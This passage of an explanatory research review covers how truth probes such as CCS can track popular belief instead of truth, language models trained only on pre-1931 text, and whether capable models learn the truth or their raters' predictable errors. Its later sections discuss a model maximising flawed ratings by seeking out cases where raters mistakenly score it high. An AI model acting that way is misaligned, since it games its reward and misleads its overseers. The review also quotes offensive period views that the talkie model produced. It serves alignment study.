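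The researchers then tested whether the small models they had trained could predict how an author would use an operator the author had never used in the training text. When that text contained a group of truthful authors, the models predicted true statements from truthful authors and false ones from untruthful authors. Without such a group, there was no clear pattern, and the models usually gave the operator's false meaning even for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in the training text had been wrong about that operator.

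In this simulation, "true" is only a label that the researchers gave to one of two meanings. If they had swapped the labels, the models would have learned the same two groups. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn that certain authors agree with one another across subjects, but not that it can tell which group is right. A model could just as well learn a persona from a community of conspiracy theorists who agree on many subjects.

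Probes could also read both answers from the models' activations, whichever type of author was writing. They recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false one in 79–96%, far more often than the answer to an unrelated operation. If larger models work the same way, their activations may contain both a popular myth and its correction, and a reward based on those activations would depend on which one the probe had learned to read.

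### What a truth signal could follow

Researchers train truth probes mostly on uncontroversial statements. On these, the signals for what is true, what most people would say, and what careful writers would say would look almost identical. They differ only on statements like the last one in this table.

| Statement | Most people | Careful writers |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | True |
| 22 + 59 = 237 | False | False |
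| People learn best in their preferred learning style | True | False |

If misconceptions make up 2% of the training statements, a probe that tracks popular belief can still classify 98% of them correctly. High accuracy on a general test therefore does not show whether a probe tracks truth or popular belief.

One way to avoid relying on labels is to look for a signal that behaves logically. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a set of yes-or-no questions and adds "Yes" to one copy of each and "No" to the other. It records the model's activations for both copies and removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that the probe does not simply detect the added word. It then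 trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), with as small a penalty as possible:

penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything, which would be consistent but useless. The formula does not use the correct answers.

Applied to the question of whether people learn best in their preferred learning style, the formula cannot tell the myth from the correction:

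| What the probe follows | p(yes) | p(no) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Careful writers | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

People who believe in learning styles also reject the claim that learning styles make no difference, so their false belief is as logically consistent as the true one. More logical checks might not help, because a popular false belief often comes with other beliefs that support it.

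Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. But they found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may not mean that the model was imitating mistakes. The datasets covered tasks such as classifying film reviews and completing stories, and none of them tested misconceptions.

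### Other signals that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the learning-styles example is one case of a general problem. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe can set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the penalty is zero. The feature could be the truth, the opinion of a political party or whether the question contains an even number of words. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe. In practice, this depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

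To test this, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and often sorted the reviews by the added word instead.

A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the proposed answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion, so the experiment does not prove that the model represented her belief.

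Another experiment avoided this difficulty because Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. In the examples, she classified texts by topic and was always wrong about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer, so a character's unstated belief is a weaker distraction than a stated one.

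Farquhar and colleagues also tested the probes on TruthfulQA, without adding a distraction. With a plain prompt, the probes did poorly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They did better when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a professor who avoids common myths, or asked for a literal reading. This effect was less systematic in the two other models. The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details of the prompt. The persona hypothesis could explain the effect, since both prompts make a careful writer more likely.

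A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained useful information about the right answers. The difficulty was finding it without labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many groups' beliefs, including superstitions, because this helps the models predict what those groups write.

### Finding labels that fit together

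Wen and colleagues tried to solve this problem by looking at many statements at once. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that a model can infer each label from all the others. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds one at a time. It gives each new statement the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, resolves contradictions, and keeps the change if the overall score improves. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

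Labels can be mutually predictable and still be wrong. If every popular claim were labeled "true" and every correction "false", a model that knew what people commonly believe could predict those labels. TruthfulQA is a useful test because Lin and colleagues chose questions with popular false answers, so labels based on popularity would be mostly wrong.

| Method | Accuracy on TruthfulQA answers |
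|---|---|
| The model's own verdict, without examples | about 60% |
| CCS | 63.0% |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chatbot model | 81.9% |
| Training on labels from the search | 90.9% |
| Training on correct labels | 92.0% |

The labels from the search were almost as useful as the correct ones. The experiment used a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned only from its corpus and not from raters, so this is good evidence that a model can distinguish popular falsehoods from published corrections using what it learned from text. With a smaller version of Llama, the search did not quite match the correct labels, but accuracy fell only moderately even when all its starting labels were wrong.

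The result is less informative about probes, because the search uses the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False", not its internal activations. CCS, which does use the activations, scored only 63.0%, even though the researchers reported its best layer and chose whichever way of reading the probe gave the higher score. The search could also have relied on the sceptical wording in many correct TruthfulQA answers. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with false answers that sound equally sceptical.

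Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The method did no better than guessing when they tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They also could not check whether Llama's training data contained TruthfulQA. This worries them less because the model scored only about 60% without examples and they had changed the format of the questions. However, the method is designed to bring out knowledge that a model does not show when asked directly, which could include memorised test answers.

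They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers and trained a reward model on the labels. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model scored about as well on average as one trained with a reward model based on human labels. The first assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming. Another reward model, from Anthropic's regular training, scored both assistants, so the comparison could not reveal any errors that model shared with the raters.

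### Tests where beliefs differ

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated the search for truth under harder conditions. They list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent in a model than truth. They tested several methods, including CCS, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, and a simpler relative of Wen and colleagues' method.

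In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the methods classified statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Although the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness.

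The second result probably overstates the danger for well-known misconceptions. The model in that test had only eight billion parameters and may not have encoded whether many of the political claims were true, which would have left little to compete with political leaning. Corrections of popular myths are much easier to find in web text. Still, the experiment shows that asking for the truth in the prompt does not ensure that a method follows it.

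*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested truth probes on claims that people believed in past eras. A separate probe that distinguished these claims from other false claims used an almost entirely different direction in the activations. A model can therefore represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". The paper cautions that its truth probes may track how probable or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. Most modern writers also reject these outdated claims, so a probe that followed today's popular opinion could pass this test as easily as one that followed experts.

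*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's usual answer while it plays a character who denies the facts. To establish the usual answer, the researchers ask the model each question five times in its normal role as an assistant and discard any question it answers incorrectly. This makes sense for detecting lies, but it also removes every misconception that the model itself repeats. On those questions, a probe that tracks popular belief would favor the wrong answer. A direct test would be to train a probe only on uncontroversial facts, apply it to the discarded questions, and check whether it scores the myth or the correction higher.

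## A model trained only on text from before 1931

The modern web contains corrections of most popular myths, even where the myths are more common than the corrections. But some errors have few or no corrections in a corpus because a whole period shared them. In 1923, the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated the number until 1956, when Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a count of 46. A model trained only on text from before 1931 couldn't get the right number by imitating careful writers, because they had it wrong too.

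Researchers can study such errors in models trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works published up to then.

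### Comparing talkie with a modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. It has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of training computation. The project offers the twin for controlled comparisons on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

In the earlier notation, c is the average error of the people who wrote the corpus. Suppose that training adds an error m of its own, for instance because the model is too small to learn arithmetic. If the two errors simply add up, then

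talkie's error = c(old text) + m

twin's error = c(web text) + m

and the difference between them is c(old text) − c(web text). An error that both models make could come from how they were built, or from a mistake common to both groups of authors. An error that only talkie makes probably comes from its text.

This only works if m is the same for both models, which is hard to ensure because software has to transcribe old text from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

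Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, although the two scored similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain the rest, but do not report how much each contributes.

Modern wording can also put talkie at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed questions that depended on modern knowledge from a test about how everyday scenes continue, then had a language model rewrite some of the rest in 1800s prose. The accuracy of Qwen3, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.2% to 52.3%, so most of Qwen3's lead disappeared.

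### Later knowledge in the old text

Some text from after 1930 got into talkie's corpus, even though Levine and colleagues used a classifier to screen out documents with anachronistic phrases. Library records can give the wrong date, and old books can contain later introductions or footnotes. One published answer correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and lists his New Deal laws. The caption attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, but the main text attributes the knowledge to an earlier, smaller version. The larger model can also give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

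Luo and colleagues asked talkie's chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930. For 0.9% of them, or about nine events, it gave correct information that was not in the question, but it never also gave the right year. This probably understates the leakage, because the model gave such information, with or without the right year, for only 53.3% of earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at that rate, nine recalled events imply about 17 leaked ones. The number could be higher, since leaked events presumably appear in fewer documents and so may be recalled less often.

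The researchers traced some leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. An early version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which passed the date filter because the series began in 1789. They warn that later social values are harder to detect than later events.

The chat version of talkie has another source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, considers the chat model "not entirely pure" for this reason. A comparison with the twin should therefore use the base version of talkie, which had none of this extra training.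 Most published examples of talkie's answers come from the chat version.

Talkie's answers also don't reliably reflect the year 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested the model before its release reports that he asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the current president. An outdated answer may therefore repeat a belief that writers had already corrected by 1930.

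### Unknown facts, false beliefs and moral views

Some of talkie's wrong answers are failed predictions about things nobody could have known, and a well-informed person in 1930 could have made them too. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a 2026 in which steamships link London and New York in ten days. Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely, although its output included warnings of lingering hostility in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan.

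This is the only one of the three categories that researchers have measured systematically. Levine and colleagues gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte of text. Events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the figure levelled off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model trained on classical Chinese, notes that researchers should compare such a rise with results from a control model. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, Talkie's average rose from 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.61 after it, while the average for the control, a modern Llama model, stayed fairly flat.

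For falsehoods that people generally believed, there seem to be only anecdotes. Users of the chat version posted an answer claiming that most people in India were content under British rule. Many British writers of the time would have agreed, but Indian nationalists publicly rejected the claim. One user got the answer that the American Civil War had nothing to do with abolishing slavery, and another that slavery was its immediate cause. Both views were in print before 1931, so these answers resemble the misconceptions that have published corrections in web text. They do not show an error that the whole period shared.

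A wrong answer can also sound old-fashioned without reflecting any belief of the period. One user received an answer from Talkie stating that a current able to pass through a resistance of 100 ohms has a pressure of 100 volts. Physicists had known the correct relation between voltage, current and resistance since the 1820s. If the twin made similar mistakes about electricity, the likely cause would be the models' size or training rather than the age of the text.

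Evidence about moral views is anecdotal too. Users posted some of talkie's answers, including ones claiming that India must remain part of the British Empire, that poor people are unable or unwilling to provide for themselves, and that Jews had oppressed Germany and Poland. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its training text and can produce offensive answers.

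Such views often combine factual claims with moral ones. Evidence could show whether most Indians were content under British rule, but it could not settle on its own whether Britain had a right to govern them. The people who wrote the corpus were also unrepresentative. When the historian asked 70 copies of talkie about their age, profession and home, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist. A view that dominates the corpus was common among people who published in English, but it may not have been common among everyone else.

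### Evidence that contradicts a shared belief

A corpus can contain the evidence against a belief even if none of its authors drew the right conclusion. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Some astronomers looked for an unseen planet to explain the difference. Albert Einstein explained it in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. Someone reading only text from before 1915 would have found the discrepancy and several wrong explanations, but not the right one.

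In principle, a few observations can outweigh the agreement of nearly all authors. Suppose that this agreement justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a belief. The text also reports three independent observations, each ten times more likely if the belief is false. The odds then become

99 / (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.099,

which means the belief has about a 9% chance of being true. However, there may still be a 99% chance that the next author will state it.

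Training on text pushes a model towards estimating what authors believed, because it has to predict what they write. Training favours a separate estimate of what is true only where that improves the model's predictions, for example of measurements reported elsewhere in the text. Even a model that represented both would normally repeat the authors' belief in its answers. A probe could then correct an error shared across the corpus only if it read the estimate of what is true.

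It is uncertain whether current models make the first estimate at all. Krestnikov's small models learned regular mismatches between a false rule and the recorded counts as one more rule. The language model that learned from simulated experts also had difficulty combining facts that no single source contained. Finding a new theory is harder still, because the model has to invent the explanation as well as connect the evidence.

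*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examines this difficulty mathematically, defining a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. Under assumptions that Kalai and Vempala used in 2024, no learning algorithm can make a discovery, roughly because it has no way to tell unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods. The paper therefore adds a small "frontier" of conjectures where discoveries are possible. Observations that contradict accepted beliefs could help a model find that frontier by showing which beliefs are in doubt.

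*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) questions whether generalizing from data and deducing consequences are enough for some discoveries. Its example is Max Planck's assumption that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, which was not part of classical mechanics.

### Attempts to test for rediscovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity independently. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests using later work, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Prompting a modern model to imitate an earlier period would not work as a test, because its training data already describes the discoveries. Prompting does not reliably reproduce even the style. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make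 its output consistent with the period.

Several teams have trained models with earlier cutoffs. Luo and colleagues describe most of those in the table. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, gives details of Ranke-4B.

| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Britain, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion |
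| GPT-1900 | English, before 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 project comes closest to testing whether contradicting evidence can correct a belief. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

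The score is weak evidence of rediscovery. The prompts include the contradicting observations, so the model need not find them among millions of pages. If the reward compares answers with modern physics, training may also supply part of the solution. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also states that the project's standard base model includes some text from after 1900. The project has since trained a version on more strictly filtered data, as well as *GPT-1905*, whose cutoff falls just before Einstein published special relativity.

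Levine and colleagues tested whether talkie and smaller models trained on the same kind of text could learn computer programming, which their corpus could not have taught them. Each prompt contained example Python programs, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The historical models did far worse than their modern counterparts, but improved slowly with scale. They solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Solving these problems shows some ability to use new information, but does not require rejecting an old belief.

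An error that a few authors had corrected may be much easier for a model to overcome than one that nobody had corrected. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether models the size of GPT-2 could discover zero from arithmetic that did not include it. The models failed, but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero. Models that had first learned from ordinary language needed about half as many examples.

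Much stronger systems also miss explanations that their data supports. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to work out the laws of 80 invented worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts across nine models, the agent had collected enough data but had not found the correct equations, which passed the hidden tests when fitted to that data.

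### Probing historical models

No published study appears to have tested whether a historical model's internal representations separate truth from the beliefs of its period. The earlier experiments with outdated beliefs used modern models, whose training text included the corrections. Talkie and its twin allow a better test because researchers can download both and examine their activations.

Researchers would first train a separate truth probe on each base model, using statements on which writers in 1930 and writers today agree. They would then apply the probes to statements on which the two groups disagree. The table shows what talkie's probe would output if it tracked the general belief of the 1920s and what it would output if it tracked the truth.

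| Statement | General belief in the 1920s | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | True | True |
| Human cells have 48 chromosomes | True | False |
| The continents were once joined | False | True |

The third statement tests an error that a few people had already corrected. Alfred Wegener had argued since 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, citing matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. The twin's probe should classify all three statements correctly. If it did not, a failure by talkie's probe would be weak evidence that the old text was the cause.

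If talkie's probe rated Wegener's theory as true, researchers would still have to rule out that later text had leaked into its training data. They would also need to test minority theories that later proved wrong, such as the theory of an unseen planet near Mercury. A probe that rated all minority theories highly might only be detecting scientific language. Rating the correct minority theories above equally common false ones would be more informative, though the difference could still come from better arguments by their supporters rather than the model's own use of the evidence.

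To match the theories fairly, researchers would need to count how often writers in the corpus support and reject each one. Levine and colleagues had not released the corpus as of April 2026, but Willison reports that Levine planned to share the data or at least scripts to reproduce it.

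## Whether a capable model learns the truth or the rater's mistakes

A model can learn from its training text what is true, what most people believe and what careful writers believe. When a developer then trains it on ratings that are partly wrong, it could learn to give true answers, and John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has described how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, expects it to learn to give whatever answers the raters would approve.

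### Labels too noisy to imitate

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, starts with a model trained only to predict its data. Such models represent many things simply. For instance, a single direction in the activations responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The concept keeps the information about a tree that matters at a distance and leaves out details such as the position of every molecule, so a model that uses it can predict well with little computation. He thinks "human values" may also be a natural abstraction, and gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent them simply.

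Suppose a developer then trains this model on data about what people want. Any such data measures human values imperfectly, but Wentworth considers the case where it is also very noisy. Human values might then predict the labels about as well as a detailed account of how the developer collected them would. Because the model already represents human values, it can easily use that representation to predict the labels. It might never learn to use an account of the raters instead, even though that would predict the labels slightly better.

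For this to work, the labels must be good enough to point to human values but too poor for the model to learn how the raters produced them. Wentworth warns that no labels may meet both conditions, and expects that for most training objectives even a little data would teach a model the difference between the two. If the model does represent human values simply, he gives this path a 10–20% chance of success. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

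### Errors that a model can predict

Yudkowsky in effect replied to this argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, which is on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. In point 20, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of the ratings therefore includes these errors, and a system that pursues the highest ratings will favour cases where raters mistakenly give high scores.

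The two arguments assume different kinds of error. No rule predicts idiosyncratic errors, so a model of the raters cannot predict noisy labels any better than the truth does. If the raters share an error, a model of the raters predicts their labels better than the truth does on every question the error affects, and its advantage grows with the number of labels.

A simple calculation shows how large Wentworth's window could be. Suppose the labels are "true" or "false" and a rule disagrees with a share e of them. A model that follows the rule does best by giving the rule's answer a probability of 1 − e. Its average training penalty is then

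h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

measured in bits. This is the penalty used for the chess models, with logarithms to base 2.

Now suppose raters share an error on 5% of the questions and also slip at random on 20% of all questions. The labels disagree with the truth 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% of the time, but with a rule that describes the raters' shared beliefs only 20% of the time. Since h(0.23) = 0.778 and h(0.20) = 0.722, that rule saves 0.056 bits per label. If its extra detail takes 1,000 bits to store, it becomes the better explanation after about 18,000 labels.

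There must also be enough labels to identify the truth. Picking one concept out of about a million takes 20 bits, and each label provides 1 − 0.778 = 0.222 bits, so identifying it takes about 90 labels. In this example, Wentworth's window runs from 90 to 18,000 labels.

| Random slips | Labels needed to identify the truth | Labels after which the rater rule wins, if the model must learn it (1,000 bits) | The same, if the model already represents it (4 bits) |
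|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 4,600 | 18 |
| 20% | 90 | 18,000 | 71 |
| 40% | 850 | 180,000 | 720 |

The numbers are invented, and neural networks follow this trade-off between simplicity and fit only roughly. Noisier labels raise both ends of the window. If the raters shared no errors, the window would have no upper end, because the truth and the rater rule would predict the labels equally well.

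The last column illustrates an objection that a reader made to Wentworth. A model that predicts people well will represent human values, but also what various groups say about values, because the corpus is full of such statements. Labels based on what people say will match one of those groups' statements better than they match the values themselves. If the model already has a concept of what that group says, training needs only a few bits to select it, and so settles on the rater rule before there are enough labels to identify the truth. Wentworth agreed and said his estimate of 10–20% basically came from this. The reader suggested temporarily removing the model's concepts of what people say, but doubted that this would work.

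### Having a concept and pursuing it

In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked Wentworth why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that a slight error everywhere would be harmless. He worries that ratings are very wrong in some situations, and that a capable system trained to maximise them will end up there.

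One of his everyday examples of such errors was a day at a theme park. Queues might take up 95% of the day but only about 30% of a visitor's memory of it, so a rating given afterwards would be too high. A commenter added that most people, if asked how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia, will say there is no limit. People give this answer because it sounds right, and averaging more answers would not correct it.

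Tyre suggested that a trillion varied examples of happy people might define happiness closely enough for a model to learn what we mean. Wentworth agreed that a model would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thought it could do so without any labels. But he expected the model to aim for its concept of the rating process instead of happiness, because pursuing high ratings earns more reward whenever the two diverge during training.

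Tyre objected that early in training a model has no detailed picture of the rating process, so it might first learn simpler rules, such as not hurting people. Wentworth replied that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it plans using explicit concepts instead of relying on fixed habits. Tyre was not convinced, because GPT-4 seemed to him both fairly general and mostly a collection of overlapping habits. Neither had experiments that could settle the question.

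Commenters also argued about whether maximising a flawed rating must go wrong. A rating is the sum of an output's true value and the raters' error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an output rated 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average. Choosing the highest-rated outputs then still improves the true value, but by less than it raises the rating. Another commenter replied that the error usually isn't independent. If raters follow a rule of their own, the outputs that score highest by that rule tend to have the largest errors.

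### Weak models in the place of raters

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes. Collin Burns had earlier developed CCS, the method that looks for truth without labels. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues used small models as stand-ins for fallible human raters:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which gave them a weak supervisor with a known error rate.
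2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do (the ceiling).

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student scores 0% if it does no better than its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels. In an image-recognition test, the supervisor was AlexNet, a model from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the images correctly. The student reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, a score of 41.5%.

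The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful simple change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence, which raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap |
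| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors; over 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, which added 10–20 points |

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but they did worst on the task most like RLHF, where the "correct" labels were human raters' preferences. Recovering the whole gap on that task would have meant predicting those preferences as well as the large model could, including any errors the raters shared.

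The change that worked best on language questions lets the student trust its own judgement. Ordinary training pushes the student towards the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues instead used the target

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict is its current prediction turned into a plain 0 or 1, and α rises to at most 0.75. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards "true", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This helps when the student's first leaning is better than the supervisor's label. On a question where the student had absorbed a popular misconception, the same formula would reinforce it. The method also relied on knowing that about half of the answers were true.

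### Which errors the students copied

The researchers then varied the kind of error but not the number of errors. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the numbers in the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It did so often enough that it barely improved on the supervisor.

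When they replaced these mistakes with an equal number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the mistakes. Training removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones, just as averaging removes s²/n and leaves b².

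They also used several rules to create wrong labels for the language questions, again with the same error rate. One rule put all the wrong labels on the longest questions. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between the rules. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a weak model's own mistakes. With random errors, accuracy often kept rising throughout training.

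In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy by adding a line to every question that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence method, although the 4.6% figure has a margin of about 11 points.

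Human raters may be closer to this extreme case than small models are. A language model spends its first stage of training learning to predict what people write, but it gets no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic. The students' training text probably also contained answers to many of the test questions, which would make correct answers easier to bring out. The image experiment avoids this second problem because the student's underlying model was trained without labelled images.

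Some students improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the gap recovered on language questions and 5 on raters' preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and recover none of the gap. This is consistent with the upper end of Wentworth's window.

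Training on the weak supervisor's flawed labels also made the model's internal representation of the right answer easier to read. On a subset of the language questions, a probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had learned from the weak supervisor. Full training on correct labels reached 82%.

### Theory and tests since 2023

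The percentages describe models that later systems have far surpassed, but researchers still use the same design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that later work has adopted the three steps. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several modifications and found that only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Methods without a supervisor have also had mixed results, with a success on TruthfulQA but failures in tests by Canavan and colleagues.

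Theorists have meanwhile tried to explain how a student can beat the supervisor it learns from. Charikar and colleagues derived an influential inequality in 2024, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels after training, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.05 and ε zero, the student's error is at most 0.15. The guaranteed improvement comes from the misfit. If the student can reproduce the supervisor's errors completely, the misfit is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

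The 2025 paper points out that such analyses often assume the student can represent the correct answer, and do not explain why the student usually has to be larger. It also identifies an ideal case in which ε disappears and the student's predictions match the probability-weighted average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. This average would remove errors that differ between the possible supervisors and keep any they share.

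Proofs for simple networks show that the outcome also depends on the amount of data and when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studied small image networks with a simple supervisor and a more complex student. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but further training could make it worse, as Burns and colleagues had also observed. With little data, the student memorised its labels, and whether this did harm depended on how many examples it had.

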